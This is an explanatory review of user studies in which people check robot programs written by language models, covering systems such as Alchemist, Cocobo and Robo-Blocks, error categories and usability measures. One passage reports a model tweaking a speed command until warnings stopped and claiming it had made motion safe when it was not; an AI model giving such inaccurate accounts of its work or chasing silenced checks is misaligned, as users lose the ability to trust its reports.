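# User studies of people writing and checking robot programs generated by language models

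## What end users do when a language model writes the robot's program

End-user robot programming lets people who are not professional robot programmers decide what a robot does. The end user may be a biologist who wants a robot arm to pour reagents, or a carer who wants one to hand over a cup. Conventional programming requires knowledge of motion planning and control that few of these people have. Researchers have tried to make programming easier with graphical blocks, flow diagrams and methods in which the user demonstrates the movement. But the user often still has to supply the program's logic, as Karli, Chen and colleagues point out in *Alchemist* (2024).

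With large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, a person can instead describe the task in ordinary language and have the model write the robot's program. In these systems, the end user still has to check whether the program is right. Since 2023, several research groups have watched people use such systems in small laboratory studies. Some participants were novices, with little or no experience of programming or robots. Others were domain workers, such as pharmacists or biologists, who know the job the robot is to do but not how to program it.

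### From the request to the moving robot

Alchemist, built by Karli and colleagues, is a fair example of the process. The user places printed markers in the workspace so that a camera can locate the objects, then types or speaks a request. GPT-4 returns a Python program with an explanation. The user reads the explanation, looks at a three-dimensional preview of what the arm will do, and either asks for changes in the chat or edits the code. Once satisfied, the user runs the program on the robot. In *Cocobo* (Ge, Dai and colleagues, 2024), the system first turns the conversation into a list of requirements, and the model writes the program only after the user has approved the list. The other steps follow the same order, and the user returns to the request whenever a check finds a problem.

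The model combines commands from a function library, a fixed set of things the robot can do, instead of commanding the motors directly. The prompt (the text the model receives) names each function, describes its inputs and units, and instructs the model to use only these functions. Models do not always follow this instruction, so Alchemist adds "By using the function library you are provided" to the start of every request a user types.

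Libraries differ widely in what they leave to the model. Cocobo's library has five commands for a talking service robot: start on a wake word, go to a place, say something, ask something, and detect whether a person is there. Alchemist's has functions at two levels. `pour(target_name)` carries out a whole pouring movement, while `move(x,y,z,roll,pitch,yaw)` moves the gripper to a single position and angle. Karli and colleagues describe the low-level functions as more flexible and more prone to error, which makes sense, since the model has more numbers to get wrong. The library in Woods and Seifi's *SkillComposer* (2026) starts with five functions and grows as the system adds longer routines extracted from programs it has already accepted.

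The library also limits what anyone can repair. Kim, White and colleagues (2026) noticed in *RoboCritics* that when an arm moved too fast, the model kept adjusting the number in a `reduce_speed` command until the warnings stopped, and never switched to a different motion. An end user may therefore spot a fault that no available command can fix.

### What the user gets to look at

Users can check a program by reading its code, but most of these systems are designed on the assumption that novices would rather not. Alchemist hides its code editor until the user opens it, and shows only the explanation in the chat. Cocobo draws a flowchart next to the conversation, and the user can add, remove or reconnect its steps. Other systems represent commands as graphical blocks that the user arranges on the screen. SkillComposer lists the functions the program called, with a short explanation, beside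 a live view of a simulated robot. RoboCritics shows the code and a simulation that the user can replay. Some participants also saw warnings from automatic tests of the robot's movement.

Some of these views are more trustworthy than others. A language model writes the explanation, and in Cocobo a language model also produces the flowchart from the code, so either can differ from what the program does. In a test without participants, Kim and colleagues found that the model often wrote that it had lowered the speed for safety, but the resulting motion was still unsafe. A simulation has the advantage of running the program itself, but its accuracy depends on how closely it matches the real room. In RoboCritics, the developers had entered the position of every object by hand.

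### A short program with three faults

The program below is an invented example with commands similar to those in RoboCritics. The request is "Put the cup on the tray." The prompt gives positions in metres, with the cup at x = 0.30, y = 0.10 and the tray at x = 0.50, y = −0.20.

```
1   lib = FunctionLib()
2   lib.open_gripper()
3   lib.move_to(0.30, 0.10, 0.25)    # above the cup
4   lib.move_to(0.30, 0.10, 0.05)    # down to the cup
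5   lib.close_gripper()
6   lib.move_to(0.30, 0.10, 0.25)    # lift the cup
7   lib.reduce_speed(5)              # carry it gently
8   lib.move_to(0.50, 0.20, 0.25)    # above the tray
9   lib.move_to(0.50, 0.20, 0.05)    # down to the tray
10  lib.open_gripper()
```

Line 1 uses the function library, but no earlier line imports it, so Python stops there with an error. Lines 8 and 9 are missing a minus sign, so the arm would set the cup down 40 centimetres from the tray. Line 7 slows the arm, but suppose the swing towards the tray still exceeds 1 metre per second, the speed above which RoboCritics issues a warning.

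| Fault | In the code | In an explanation or flowchart | In simulation | On the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing import | Visible to someone who knows Python | Not visible | The program stops with an error message | The program stops before the arm moves |
| Wrong tray position | Visible to someone who compares the numbers with the prompt | Easily lost behind "place the cup on the tray" | The cup lands beside the tray, if the scene is accurate | The cup lands beside the tray |
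| Excess speed | Line 7 looks like a precaution | "Carry it gently" is reassuring | Visible if playback runs at true speed or an automatic test measures it | Visible, with the cup already in motion |

The missing import also hides the other two faults, because nobody can see the cup land in the wrong place until the program runs. A user who clears the error message and feels finished still has the harder checking to do. Being better at reading code would not always help, either. In an example from *CaP-X* (2026), a benchmark for models that write robot code, the program requested a grasp position from another component while running and received an invalid one, which did not appear anywhere in the program's text.

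### The error types that researchers described in 2023

The distinction between a program that stops and one that runs but does the wrong thing comes from early tests of the models without end users. In *Forgetful Large Language Models*, Chen and Huang (2023) had ChatGPT (version 3.5), Google's Bard and the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2 write a program for a robot arm to pick up a 25 mL graduated cylinder, pour its contents into a beaker and put the cylinder back. Each model wrote the program ten times, and none of the 30 programs completed the task.

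Chen and Huang sorted the faults into interpretation errors and execution errors. Interpretation errors stop the program from running, and include undefined names, broken syntax, missing imports, and mistakes in setting up the Robot Operating System, the software that links the program to the robot. Execution errors occur in programs that can run. Some are factual. In one example, the program set the cylinder's height to 6.5 centimetres, although the prompt gave it as 15.5. Others are physical, as when a program finished pouring, lowered the cylinder towards the beaker and opened the gripper.

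In their trials, all 30 programs contained an execution error, and only five contained an interpretation error. This matters for checking because the interpreter reports interpretation errors automatically, often with a hint about the cause, but someone has to see the robot do the wrong thing to discover an execution error.

Chen and Huang called the models "forgetful" because their programs so often departed from facts in the prompt. The experiment did not examine what caused this inside the models. Telling the models to treat everything in the prompt as fact did not fix the problem. It helped much more to provide a function that looked up each object's dimensions, so that the models no longer had to copy them, and to repeat the main constraints on pouring in the request. ChatGPT then completed the task in six of ten trials and LLaMA-2 in four. Bard completed it in eight according to the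 table of trials, although the text gives 70%. The mix of errors also changed. Execution errors now appeared in five of the 30 programs, while interpretation errors rose from five programs to twelve.

In *Deploying and Evaluating LLMs to Program Service Mobile Robots*, Hu, Lucchetti and colleagues (2023) worked on a larger scale with robots that move around a building, fetch things and talk to people. Their function library had eight commands, including `go_to`, `pick`, `ask` and `get_current_location`. Their benchmark, RoboEval, contains 16 tasks, each in five wordings, and they had GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2, CodeLlama and StarCoder write 50 programs for every wording. A simplified simulator tracked rooms, objects and people, and a checker tested whether each program had done the right things in the right order.

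RoboEval divides failures into three classes:

- Python errors, where the code fails to run or gets stuck.
- Robot execution errors, where the program attempts something impossible, such as driving to a room that does not exist or picking up an object with the gripper already full.
- Task completion errors, where everything runs and the task is still not done.

Chen and Huang's category of execution errors roughly covers the last two of these. The excess speed in the cup example doesn't fit well into either scheme. RoboEval's simulator has no physics, and Chen and Huang excluded motion-planning failures that did not come from the generated code.

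The most common task completion failures came from the instruction "Come back and tell me," which any person would find trivial. To come back, the program has to store the robot's location before it leaves. Many programs did not, and some of these sent the robot to a guessed location, such as a kitchen that the request had never mentioned. Requests that named the destination ("return to the mail room") did not have this problem. Small changes in wording also caused failures. For example, some models failed to call the `ask` function when "inquire" replaced "ask" in the request. An end user has no obvious way to know which of two equivalent sentences is more likely to fail.

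Hu and colleagues also tried filtering out faulty programs automatically. The system ran each program in the simulator, discarded it if a Python or robot execution error occurred, and had the model generate another. All five models improved. The procedure does not catch task completion errors, though, because software cannot recognise an incomplete task without a specification of what counts as complete, and a person had to write that specification for every task. Alchemist likewise repairs missing imports automatically. The faults left for the end user are therefore disproportionately those that produce no error message.

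These models are now out of date, and the 2023 failure rates are no guide to current ones, but the failure categories remain more useful. A survey of model-written code in general, *Hallucination by Code Generation LLMs* (2025), separates syntax, run-time and functional faults in much the same way and adds a class for poor code quality. *Efficient Skill Grounding via Code Refactoring with Small Language Models* (2026) still lists undefined variables, nonexistent objects and unsupported functions among the failures it records.

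With the strongest models, the difficulty seems to have shifted to physical execution. *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) analysed GPT-6 Astra controlling robots directly, without writing a program, and found that grasping was the most frequent cause of failed actions. Only 0.2% of failed actions involved the wrong object, category or order, but the study judged each action against the model's stated intention, so that figure would not capture a misreading of what a person wanted. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight coding agents on 456 hard simulated tasks. The best, GPT-6 Astra, solved 34% when it had only the robot's sensors and, on most tasks, could not start again. Neither study involved end users, but the results give little reason to think that checking has become unnecessary.

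### What the user studies measure

Some user studies compare two versions of a system. In a between-subjects design, each participant uses only one version and the researchers compare the groups, as Kim and colleagues did with 18 people. In a within-subjects design, each participant uses both versions, as Woods and Seifi's 12 participants did. Researchers usually vary the order so that practice does not favour one version.

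The most common measure is the System Usability Scale (SUS), used in the studies of Alchemist, Cocobo, RoboCritics and SkillComposer. Participants rate their agreement with ten statements about how easy the system is to use, and their answers convert to a score from 0 to 100. The score is not a percentage and does not measure whether the programs were correct. Someone could approve the faulty cup program and still honestly give the system 90. Kim and colleagues also used the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on how demanding a task felt. It covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and the person's own view of how well they did. A fault that the person never noticed would not lower that last rating.

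Task completion is a better measure because it records whether the robot did the job. It can still miss a motion fault, since a robot that moves a cup to the tray too fast still completes the task. Kim and colleagues tried to capture such faults with a program quality score. Five automatic tests, which they call critics, each gave a program 0 for an error, 1 for a warning or 2 for no issue, for a total between 0 and 10. The score reflects the problems left in the program, but not whether the participant knew about them. A participant who saw a speed warning and decided to accept it gets the same score as one who was unaware of the problem.

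Interviews have the opposite weakness. They show what people noticed and why they trusted a program, but participants can't describe a fault they missed unless the interviewer points it out. Session recordings come closest to filling this gap. Karli and colleagues used video and screen recordings to label errors and time spent debugging, and in principle such recordings can show a participant carrying on past a visible fault. They published the number and type of errors per person, but not how many errors went unnoticed.

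A miss is a fault that was present in what a person checked but that the person did not notice. Identifying misses therefore requires both a list of the faults present and evidence of which ones the participant detected. None of the standard measures provides both. The most direct way to get them is to plant known faults and ask people to find them, which also gives a miss rate, the share of faults that people overlooked.

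## Life scientists and roboticists program a laboratory arm

Karli and colleagues tested Alchemist with five life scientists who had little experience with robots and five robotics students who had little experience with laboratory work. They published each participant's results, so readers can check how much the averages depend on individuals. The life scientists are the more interesting group because the system is meant for them. Laboratory work involves long hours of precise, repetitive and sometimes hazardous steps, and whenever a protocol changes, someone with robotics training has to set up the robot again.

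### What Alchemist shows and what it adds

Besides the chat and the preview, Alchemist's screen has a Python terminal with built-in commands for inspecting, running and saving programs. The developers hid the code editor by default to avoid overwhelming people. Reading the program was therefore optional, and four of the five life scientists never opened the editor.

A user who doesn't read the code has to rely on the explanation, the preview and the moving arm. The preview depends on printed markers, whose pointed ends indicate how the gripper should approach. The markers are not tied to particular objects, so the user has to specify which vessel is where. If the user gets this wrong, the program and the preview will contain the same mistake, so the preview may look correct.

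The developers meant the library's whole-movement commands for people with little coding experience, and the single-position commands for those who wanted more control. They steer GPT-4 towards one set of commands or the other through its initial instructions, without changing the library. They don't report results separately for the two sets, so the study can't show whether the whole-movement commands led to fewer errors.

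Alchemist also changes the user's request before GPT-4 receives it. Besides the opening reminder to use the function library, it adds a closing instruction to return the arm to its home position. Certain words trigger further instructions:

| Word in the request | Instruction that Alchemist adds | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "add" | Use the marker's location | Objects should appear in the virtual scene where their markers are |
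| "pour" | Call the pouring function without first moving above the beaker, then put the vessel back on the table before opening the gripper | GPT-4 misused the pouring function and made wrong assumptions about it |
| "function", "generic" or "code" | End with an example call of any new function | A function does nothing until something calls it |

The developers wrote these instructions as problems came up, so they had already tried to fix the task's known faults before the participants worked on it. The pouring instruction is almost identical to a sentence that Chen and Huang, who also worked on Alchemist, had used against the same mistakes in their earlier tests. It depends on a keyword, so a request to "empty" a cylinder into the beaker would not trigger it. Karli and colleagues acknowledge that a very different application would need different instructions.

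The automatic check that repairs missing imports also looks for missing setup of the Robot Operating System or the function library, and for problems with the Python version. It cannot detect when a program pours into the wrong vessel.

GPT-4 could take in only a limited amount of text, so Alchemist cuts out the middle of the chat history when it becomes too long. The model could then stop receiving a correction that a user made halfway through. This would mainly affect people who debug by chatting, but the study does not report whether it happened to anyone.

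### Making growth medium with beads

The task imitated preparing LB medium, a nutrient mixture for growing bacteria. The robot had to pick up several graduated cylinders and pour their contents into a beaker. For safety, the study used beads instead of reagents and plastic vessels instead of glassware.

The life scientists were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers in biology, chemistry and biophysics, aged 25 to 29. The roboticists were graduate students of about the same age. Four of the life scientists were women and four of the roboticists were men.

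Participants read a manual, watched a short video and completed a training task that used every part of the system, with an experimenter guiding them. The experimenter then gave them the main task and went behind a divider. The instructions asked participants to have the system write general, reusable functions, but let them choose between using those functions and giving the robot one step at a time. The experimenter was to step in only if the system failed badly or the participant spent more than 45 minutes on the task, and then to give just enough help for the participant to continue. Afterwards, participants completed the SUS questionnaire and an interview, and the researchers extracted times and errors from video and screen recordings.

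### Results for the ten participants

In the table below, N1 to N5 are the life scientists and E1 to E5 are the roboticists. Times are in minutes and seconds. "Idle" means time on the task away from the system, such as thinking or reading the manual. Name, syntax and import errors are interpretation errors, while factual and physical errors are execution errors.

| | Programming | Debugging | Idle | Total | Errors | Debugging method | General functions | SUS |
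|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | 32:48 | 24:18 | 8:24 | 65:30 | 2 (name, physical) | prompt | yes | 72.5 |
| N2 | 9:01 | 0:00 | 26:11 | 35:12 | 0 | – | no | 52.5 |
| N3 | 13:24 | 1:20 | 59:28 | 74:12 | 1 (syntax) | prompt | no | 72.5 |
| N4 | 44:35 | 32:06 | 14:30 | 91:11 | 5 (name, factual, syntax, import) | prompt | no | 12.5 |
| N5 | 15:57 | 10:35 | 22:33 | 49:05 | 1 (factual) | prompt | yes | 70 |
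| **Mean** | 23:09 | 13:40 | 26:13 | 63:02 | 1.8 | | | 56 |
| E1 | 20:09 | 13:25 | 33:12 | 54:46 | 2 (factual, syntax) | edit code | yes | 70 |
| E2 | 32:29 | 14:21 | 74:17 | 121:07 | 1 (name) | edit code | no | 62.5 |
| E3 | 14:00 | 4:02 | 50:57 | 56:59 | 5 (name) | edit code | yes | 72.5 |
| E4 | 6:46 | 0:00 | 34:36 | 41:22 | 0 | edit code | yes | 80 |
| E5 | 10:01 | 1:24 | 24:15 | 35:40 | 1 (name) | prompt | yes | 57.5 |
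| **Mean** | 16:41 | 6:38 | 43:27 | 61:59 | 1.8 | | | 68.5 |

Both groups averaged 1.8 errors and took about an hour. The life scientists spent roughly twice as long debugging as the roboticists, who had more idle time.

The gap in mean SUS scores, 56 for the life scientists and 68.5 for the roboticists, comes mostly from N4, who gave a score of 12.5. Without that score, the life scientists' mean would be 66.9. The median is 70 in both groups. N4 had an unusually large number of camera and motion-planning failures, and complained in the interview that the robot "keeps knocking over things". The score still belongs in the data, because an arm that knocks over cylinders is hard to use whatever the cause. But the averages are weak evidence about whether life scientists in general find Alchemist harder to use.

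SUS scores also had little relation to how smoothly the sessions went. N2 was the fastest of the ten and had no counted errors, yet gave the second-lowest score. N1 spent over 24 minutes debugging and gave 72.5.

### How much the equal times show

On their project page, Karli and colleagues call the similar completion times their main result and take them as a sign that the real barrier is the interface, not users' intelligence or domain knowledge. They are more cautious in the paper, where they suggest that the life scientists benefited from knowing the task and the roboticists from knowing code and robots. They also warn that the sample is too small to draw conclusions about programming knowledge.

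Two of the published total times appear to be wrong. For eight people, programming, debugging and idle time add up to the printed total, but for E1 and E3 the printed total is exactly 12 minutes less than their sum. If the separate times are right, the roboticists averaged about 66:47 and were slightly slower than the life scientists.

A difference of a few minutes between the group averages means little when individual times ranged from 35 minutes to two hours. With the corrected totals, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from the roboticists being about 39 minutes faster to about 46 minutes slower, so the data are compatible with equal speed and with a large difference in either direction.

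Each group's knowledge may plausibly have made up for what it lacked, but this study can't test that. A test would need life scientists who program well or roboticists who know the protocol, and the study was not designed to include either. The roboticists may have been idle longer because they were unfamiliar with the laboratory task, but they could equally have been planning reusable functions or thinking before they ran anything.

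Help from the experimenter is a more serious problem. The experimenter could step in after 45 minutes, and seven of the ten participants, four life scientists and three roboticists, took longer than that. The measures that Karli and colleagues list do not include how often the experimenter helped, whom, or how. The project's website, *Revolutionizing Robot Programming with Collaborative, Intuitive Natural Language Interaction for End-Users*, describes the experimenter as observing silently during the main task, which may be true of most sessions but omits the rule for stepping in. The researchers do say that even the novices completed the task, but without a record of help, we don't know how many would have done so alone or whether help shortened the slowest times.

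It is also unclear how inexperienced the "novices" were. Participants rated their own expertise from 1 to 5. The published averages are 2.42 for programming and 1.71 for robot programming among the novices, and 4.25 and 4 among the experts. If people could choose only whole numbers, an average of five ratings must end in .0, .2, .4, .6 or .8, so three of the four averages can't come from groups of five. If one figure was cut off instead of rounded, the averages and their standard deviations would fit seven novices and four experts, or eleven people in total. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. The novices' programming ratings had a standard deviation of 1.51, which is possible with an average of 2.42 only if at least one of them chose 4 or 5.

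### Debugging by prompt and by editing code

The two groups differed more clearly in how they debugged than in speed. All four life scientists who had errors to fix went back to the chat. The table lists four of the five roboticists as editing code, but one of them, E4, had no errors and spent no time debugging, which leaves three out of four. N5 was the only life scientist to open the editor, and still debugged by prompting. N2, who had no counted errors, explained that troubleshooting alone would be difficult: "I lack the confidence to examine the code".

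Hiding the editor probably made prompting the easy choice, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the editor was also hidden from the roboticists at first and most of them opened it.

A user who changes one line by hand knows that the other lines are unchanged. After a new prompt, however, GPT-4 may return a program that differs in several places, and a user who sees only the explanation cannot easily tell where. In principle, that user should watch the whole task again, but the study did not measure whether anyone did.

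The life scientists' longer debugging time may be due as much to the errors they happened to get as to their use of prompting, though with eight people this is only a possibility. N1 and N4 alone account for more than four fifths of the group's debugging time. All four people who had a factual or physical error spent more than ten minutes debugging, including E1, who edited code. Three of these four were life scientists. Of the four people whose errors would only have stopped the program, three needed less than five minutes. N3 fixed a syntax error by prompting in 1:20, and E5 fixed a name error by prompting in 1:24, while E2 took over 14 minutes to deal with a single name error by editing.

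Chen and Huang had predicted that debugging would be especially hard for end users because they would first have to understand the generated code. Alchemist let the life scientists skip that step, which seems to have worked well enough for errors with clear messages. But when the program runs and the cylinder ends up in the wrong place, the user has to describe the problem accurately enough for the model to find its cause.

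Larger studies of ordinary programming show a similar pattern, but differ in how people learned that something was wrong. *Interleaving Natural Language Prompting with Code Editing for Solving Programming Tasks* (Pădurean, Gotovos and colleagues, 2025) reports on 13,305 interactions from 355 students in an introductory Python course. The students mostly prompted for a first solution. When it failed, many went through short rounds of editing and running it, often changing a single line. In one session, the model gave a function the wrong name. The student corrected the name by hand, but the program still failed. The student then sent it back with a new prompt and got the next version to work by adding a missing return statement.

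Almost 45% of the students who answered a question about strategy thought an equal mix of prompting and editing worked best, and only about 5% preferred prompting alone. Beginners with some teaching in Python are evidently willing to edit. The stronger students relied on editing less and needed fewer interactions overall, so editing was not simply a sign of skill. But each time the students ran their code, they learned from hidden tests whether it was right, whereas Alchemist's users had no such tests and had to judge the result themselves.

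*From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 people who write software mainly by prompting, split equally among non-developers, novice developers and professionals. Less experienced respondents relied more on prompting again and less on manual debugging, and reported more difficulty understanding the code when errors arose. Only non-developers reported never checking generated code before using it, whereas about 45% of professionals said they always did. All three groups had similar opinions of the code's quality, so the difference in checking was not simply due to trust in the code. These are self-reports about software, not observations of people with robots, but they make it less likely that the contrast in Alchemist, which had ten participants, arose by chance.

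### Errors that the count leaves out

The nine errors in each group were all faults in generated programs. Karli and colleagues write that the system's main limitations were in motion planning and in the camera's recognition of the scene, which caused failures regardless of the code. They do not report how many such failures each person had.

A person watching the arm can't easily tell these failures apart. A cylinder may fall over because the program contains a wrong height, because the camera misjudged a marker's position, or because the planner chose an awkward path. Someone who responds to a misread marker by prompting GPT-4 again is asking it to repair a program that may be correct. N4 had many camera and planning failures and spent over half an hour debugging. Some of that time may have gone to re-prompting for errors that weren't in the program, but the table doesn't show whether this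 happened.

The error count does not provide a miss rate, and it may also be incomplete. The counts for N2 and E4 are zero because the researchers identified no errors in those sessions, but the programs may still have contained errors. For example, both the participant and the person labelling the video could have missed an unnecessarily fast movement.

The mix of errors raises the same doubt. By Chen and Huang's definitions, 13 or 14 of the 18 counted errors were interpretation errors. (N4's five errors fall into four types, so one of them can't be assigned.) This is surprising at first, because the automatic check was supposed to remove most such errors, and N4 even had an import error, a type the check specifically targets. One explanation is that the added instructions reduced execution errors. In Chen and Huang's tests, too, interpretation errors outnumbered execution errors after they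 improved the prompts. The other is that execution errors were undercounted, because an odd movement is harder to count than an error message. The published results don't favour either explanation.

The table does not show how much checking people did, either. It divides the whole session into programming, debugging and idle time, so the time people spent watching the preview or the arm must be included in those categories, but it is not listed separately.

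### What the developers concluded

Karli and colleagues concluded that reliable code depends on automatic checks and well-designed prompts, and that end users need both training in prompting and instructions added on their behalf. These recommendations are sensible, but the study did not test Alchemist without the check, the added instructions or the training, so the evidence for them comes mainly from the developers' experience building the system.

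Their remaining lesson, about end users' aversion to code, draws more directly on the sessions. They recommend commands that hide complexity but still let people express what they want. They had already tried a command like this, which let users run a saved function with new inputs from the terminal without editing code. They report that the life scientists still hesitated to use general functions, though two of the five did, compared with four of the five roboticists.

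N3 preferred to give the robot step-by-step instructions, and asked it to pour from one named cylinder into the beaker and put the cylinder back gently. E1 asked for a reusable function, `pick_and_pour`, that took the vessel as an input. The researchers treat E1's approach as more advanced, and it probably is for a laboratory that prepares the same medium every day. They do not discuss an advantage of N3's approach for checking. A person who requests one pour at a time can watch each pour before asking for the next, whereas a fault in a reusable function recurs every time the function runs.

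## People with little coding experience check flowcharts and blocks

Four of the five life scientists who used Alchemist never opened the code. Other researchers have tried giving people with little coding experience something easier to read. Cocobo, which Ge and colleagues built for a Temi service robot, draws the generated program as a flowchart. In *Robo-Blocks*, Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people assemble the program from graphical blocks, with a language model suggesting what to build.

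### From code to flowchart and back

After a Cocobo user approves the list of requirements, GPT-4 writes the code, an explanation and a description of the flowchart in Mermaid, a simple text notation for diagrams. An ordinary script then converts the description into the longer data format used to display the flowchart. Ge and colleagues added Mermaid as an intermediate step because the longer format strained the model's length limit and made its output unstable.

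Users can also edit the flowchart to change the program. Each box describes a step in ordinary language instead of showing a command's settings, so a user might change "Remind the person to leave" to "Remind the person politely and wait for an answer". When the user presses the Sync Change button, GPT-4 writes new code to match. A tool called MagicDebug lets the user select one or more boxes, read an explanation of them in the chat, and ask for changes to those steps.

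GPT-4 therefore makes both conversions, from code to diagram and from diagram to code, and it can get either one wrong. Take this invented program for a robot that patrols an office after hours:

```
1  for place in [lab, studio, kitchen, lobby]:
2      goto(place)
3      if humanDetection():
4          say("The office is closing. Please leave.")
5          break
```

Line 5 is a mistake because it ends the patrol as soon as the robot has spoken to one person. An accurate flowchart would have an arrow from the reminder to the end of the program. But a model might draw the usual patrol loop, with the arrow going back to "Go to the next place", and a user who checked this diagram carefully would approve a faulty program. Running the program would expose the mistake only if the robot met someone before the last stop.

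Ge and colleagues call their flowchart descriptions accurate and stable, but they do not report how often the diagrams matched the code, and they list unstable output among the system's limitations. Research outside robotics gives some reason for caution. In *Exploring Code Analysis*, whose current version covers 21 models, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2023) had models draw control-flow graphs as one task. These graphs show the order in which a program's steps can run. They concluded that models' analyses of code vary from one attempt to the next and need validation. In *LLMCFG-TGen* (2025), models drew similar graphs from written descriptions of how people use software. The graphs mostly agreed closely with ones made by people, but in one case Gemini 3 Flash left out or misplaced a few arrows, which changed the paths through the graph.

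Conventional software can also draw flowcharts from code. In *Exploring the Potential of Program Flowcharts on Code Generation Using Multimodal LLMs*, Toi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used Visustin to do this for solutions to programming puzzles. But the boxes in their example contain lines of code such as `x = a * a`, and Cocobo was meant to spare its users from reading code.

### Sixteen people program an office robot

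Ge and colleagues recruited eight men and eight women aged 16 to 30 through social media. All had limited programming experience, and some knew chatbots better than others. They saw a sample program, watched a tutorial and practised under supervision. They then had 25 minutes for each of three tasks, but could take longer if they needed to. At any point they could send the program to the robot and watch it run.

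The table summarises the tasks. The last column is an inference from the task descriptions, not a finding of the study.

| Task | What the program had to do | What one test run could fail to show |
|---|---|---|
| After-hours patrol | Visit four places with little backtracking and remind anyone still there to leave | What the robot does after a reminder, if nobody is there during the test |
| Exhibition tour | Lead visitors to two exhibits, introduce each one and end the tour | An alternative route that depends on a visitor's answer, if the user included one |
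| Scheduled visitors | Take names and destinations from employees, guide each visitor to the right place and deal with unknown visitors | What happens when an unknown visitor arrives |

All 16 participants finished the three tasks, ten of them within the time allowed. Participants had instructions to keep debugging until they were satisfied and then signal to the researcher, so finishing meant that they thought the program was good enough. The paper's abstract claims that even people with no coding experience could customise robot programs successfully, but the only evidence of success is the participants' own judgement.

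The mean SUS score was 72.3, and 15 of the 16 participants found the conversation natural and intelligent. Twelve found the flowchart an intuitive way to represent the program and said it helped them understand the main steps without much reading. Three found the flowchart hard to use without basic programming knowledge. All of them thought the chat and the flowchart complemented each other. One participant preferred the flowchart for inserting a single action and the chat for changing the overall flow.

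Many participants had trouble with output in the wrong format, or with delays so long that the system seemed broken. Some found that the program still didn't meet their expectations after they reworded the request several times. Ge and colleagues do not say how many people had each problem, whether they found it in the flowchart or by watching the robot, or whether they eventually fixed it.

One participant also praised the system because "It would add interactive details that I did not consider". These additions are convenient, but they give users more to check. Users can compare the flowchart with their request to confirm that it includes everything they asked for, but the request doesn't help them decide whether an added step belongs.

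We can't tell from this study how much the flowchart helped, because every participant had both the chat and the flowchart. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the different views of the program in depth.

### "I'm not sure where it made changes"

The three people who struggled with the flowchart also found updates confusing, because the new version repeated so much of the old one. One of them said, "I'm not sure where it made changes".

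Asking in the chat for a change regenerates the program, as a new prompt does in Alchemist. If a user tests the exhibition tour and then asks only for a different farewell, the earlier test no longer guarantees that the robot visits the right places.

A redrawn flowchart doesn't solve this, because comparing it with the old one would produce some false alarms and could miss some real changes. The model may describe an unchanged step in different words, so a box looks new when the robot's behaviour is the same. It may also change the code behind a step and still describe the step as "Introduce the exhibit".

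Even models much newer than GPT-4 can change far more code than necessary. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, put one or two small bugs into each of 400 Python functions and asked models to repair them. The functions averaged about ten lines of executable code, and each could be repaired by changing at most two lines. In one example, changing a single line fixed the bug, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60. Both repairs passed the same tests. Three experienced developers compared pairs of repairs, and when a majority agreed, they nearly always found the smaller edit easier to review.

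When the request also asked the models to keep as much of the original code as possible, the average unnecessary change fell from 19.5% to 13.1% of the function, measured in small units such as names and operators. The models also passed the tests slightly more often. Zhu and colleagues did not test robot programs or novices, but a system like Cocobo could easily add this instruction to every request for a change. Users would have less to recheck, though they would still need some way to see what had changed.

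Cocobo's closest thing to a remedy was MagicDebug, which let users choose which steps they wanted to change. Only four of the 16 participants used it, one of them to make sure that a change applied to the selected steps. The others were neutral about it and did not find it especially useful. It is also unclear how well MagicDebug protected the rest of the program, because it could regenerate the code and flowchart.

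*Flowcode* (Tseng, Factor and colleagues, 2026) handles additions differently in a tool for students who make web animations. A model also draws the flowchart in this tool, but clicking a box highlights the corresponding lines of code. When the model suggests code for a new feature, the system inserts it, adds one box to the existing chart and offers an undo button. In a workshop with seven beginners, three started by clicking on boxes. The design shows users where an addition belongs, but the highlighting helps only people willing to look at code, which these students were there to learn.

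### Novices build programs from blocks with generated hints

In Robo-Blocks, the user puts graphical blocks together to make a program, whereas in a system for pharmacy staff the blocks display a program that a model has written. The Robo-Blocks user first develops a short story about what Misty, a low-cost social robot, should do, and can ask GPT-4o for suggestions. The model then divides the story into programming goals, with optional hints about which blocks to use and how to set them. The user builds the program from blocks for speech, facial expressions, gestures and other actions, tries it in a simulator and runs it on the robot.

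The model therefore generates only a plan, and the user checks it by trying to carry it out. The blocks connect only in permitted ways, which prevents syntax errors. The menu contains only the interface's commands, so a user can't add an invented one to the program, even if a hint recommends it.

Sato and colleagues tested the system with 14 people who had at most beginner-level programming skills. Their average age was about 31, though ages varied widely. Participants programmed their own ideas instead of a set task. Each person sketched an interaction with Misty on paper, then spent 20 minutes turning it into a story and another 20 minutes on the goals, the program and the robot. Experimenters explained the interface but did not guide design decisions.

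Eleven people opened at least one hint, and eight opened several in a row before they started to program. The researchers sorted the participants by how much they relied on hints. Two depended on them throughout, eight combined hints with their own ideas, and four worked independently. One of the four read several hints but changed nothing in response.

Four of the 14 participants could not program a task because a hint required something impossible. One person wanted Misty to go off every hour, and the hint was to use a timer block that did not exist. Participants reported searching folder after folder for a block that matched a suggestion. They seem to have trusted the hint more than the menu, at least at first. Two people had the model regenerate their tasks. Others presumably moved on, and the researchers' sketch of a typical frustrated user ends with her abandoning the task.

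Participants wrote stories that Misty could not perform, even though the screen listed the robot's abilities while they developed their stories and goals. The model also sometimes suggested actions beyond those abilities, although its instructions for generating goals described them and every available block. One participant thought the most important thing to tell users was that the robot doesn't know its environment.

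The blocks at least exposed these impossible suggestions before the robot moved. In Cocobo, however, someone could type "Set an alarm for every hour" into a flowchart box, and the box would look just like one the robot could carry out. Blocks don't expose suggestions that are possible but poor. One participant changed Misty's expression from "rage eyes" to "surprise" after reading a hint. That may well have improved the program, but she could have followed a bad hint just as easily, and the program would still have run. The study counted the people who got stuck but didn't count those who followed unsuitable advice without noticing.

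The mean SUS score was 73.85 among the 13 people whose answers were recorded. This is almost the same as Cocobo's, even though a hint had prevented more than a quarter of the group from programming a task.

### Following a program and finding its faults

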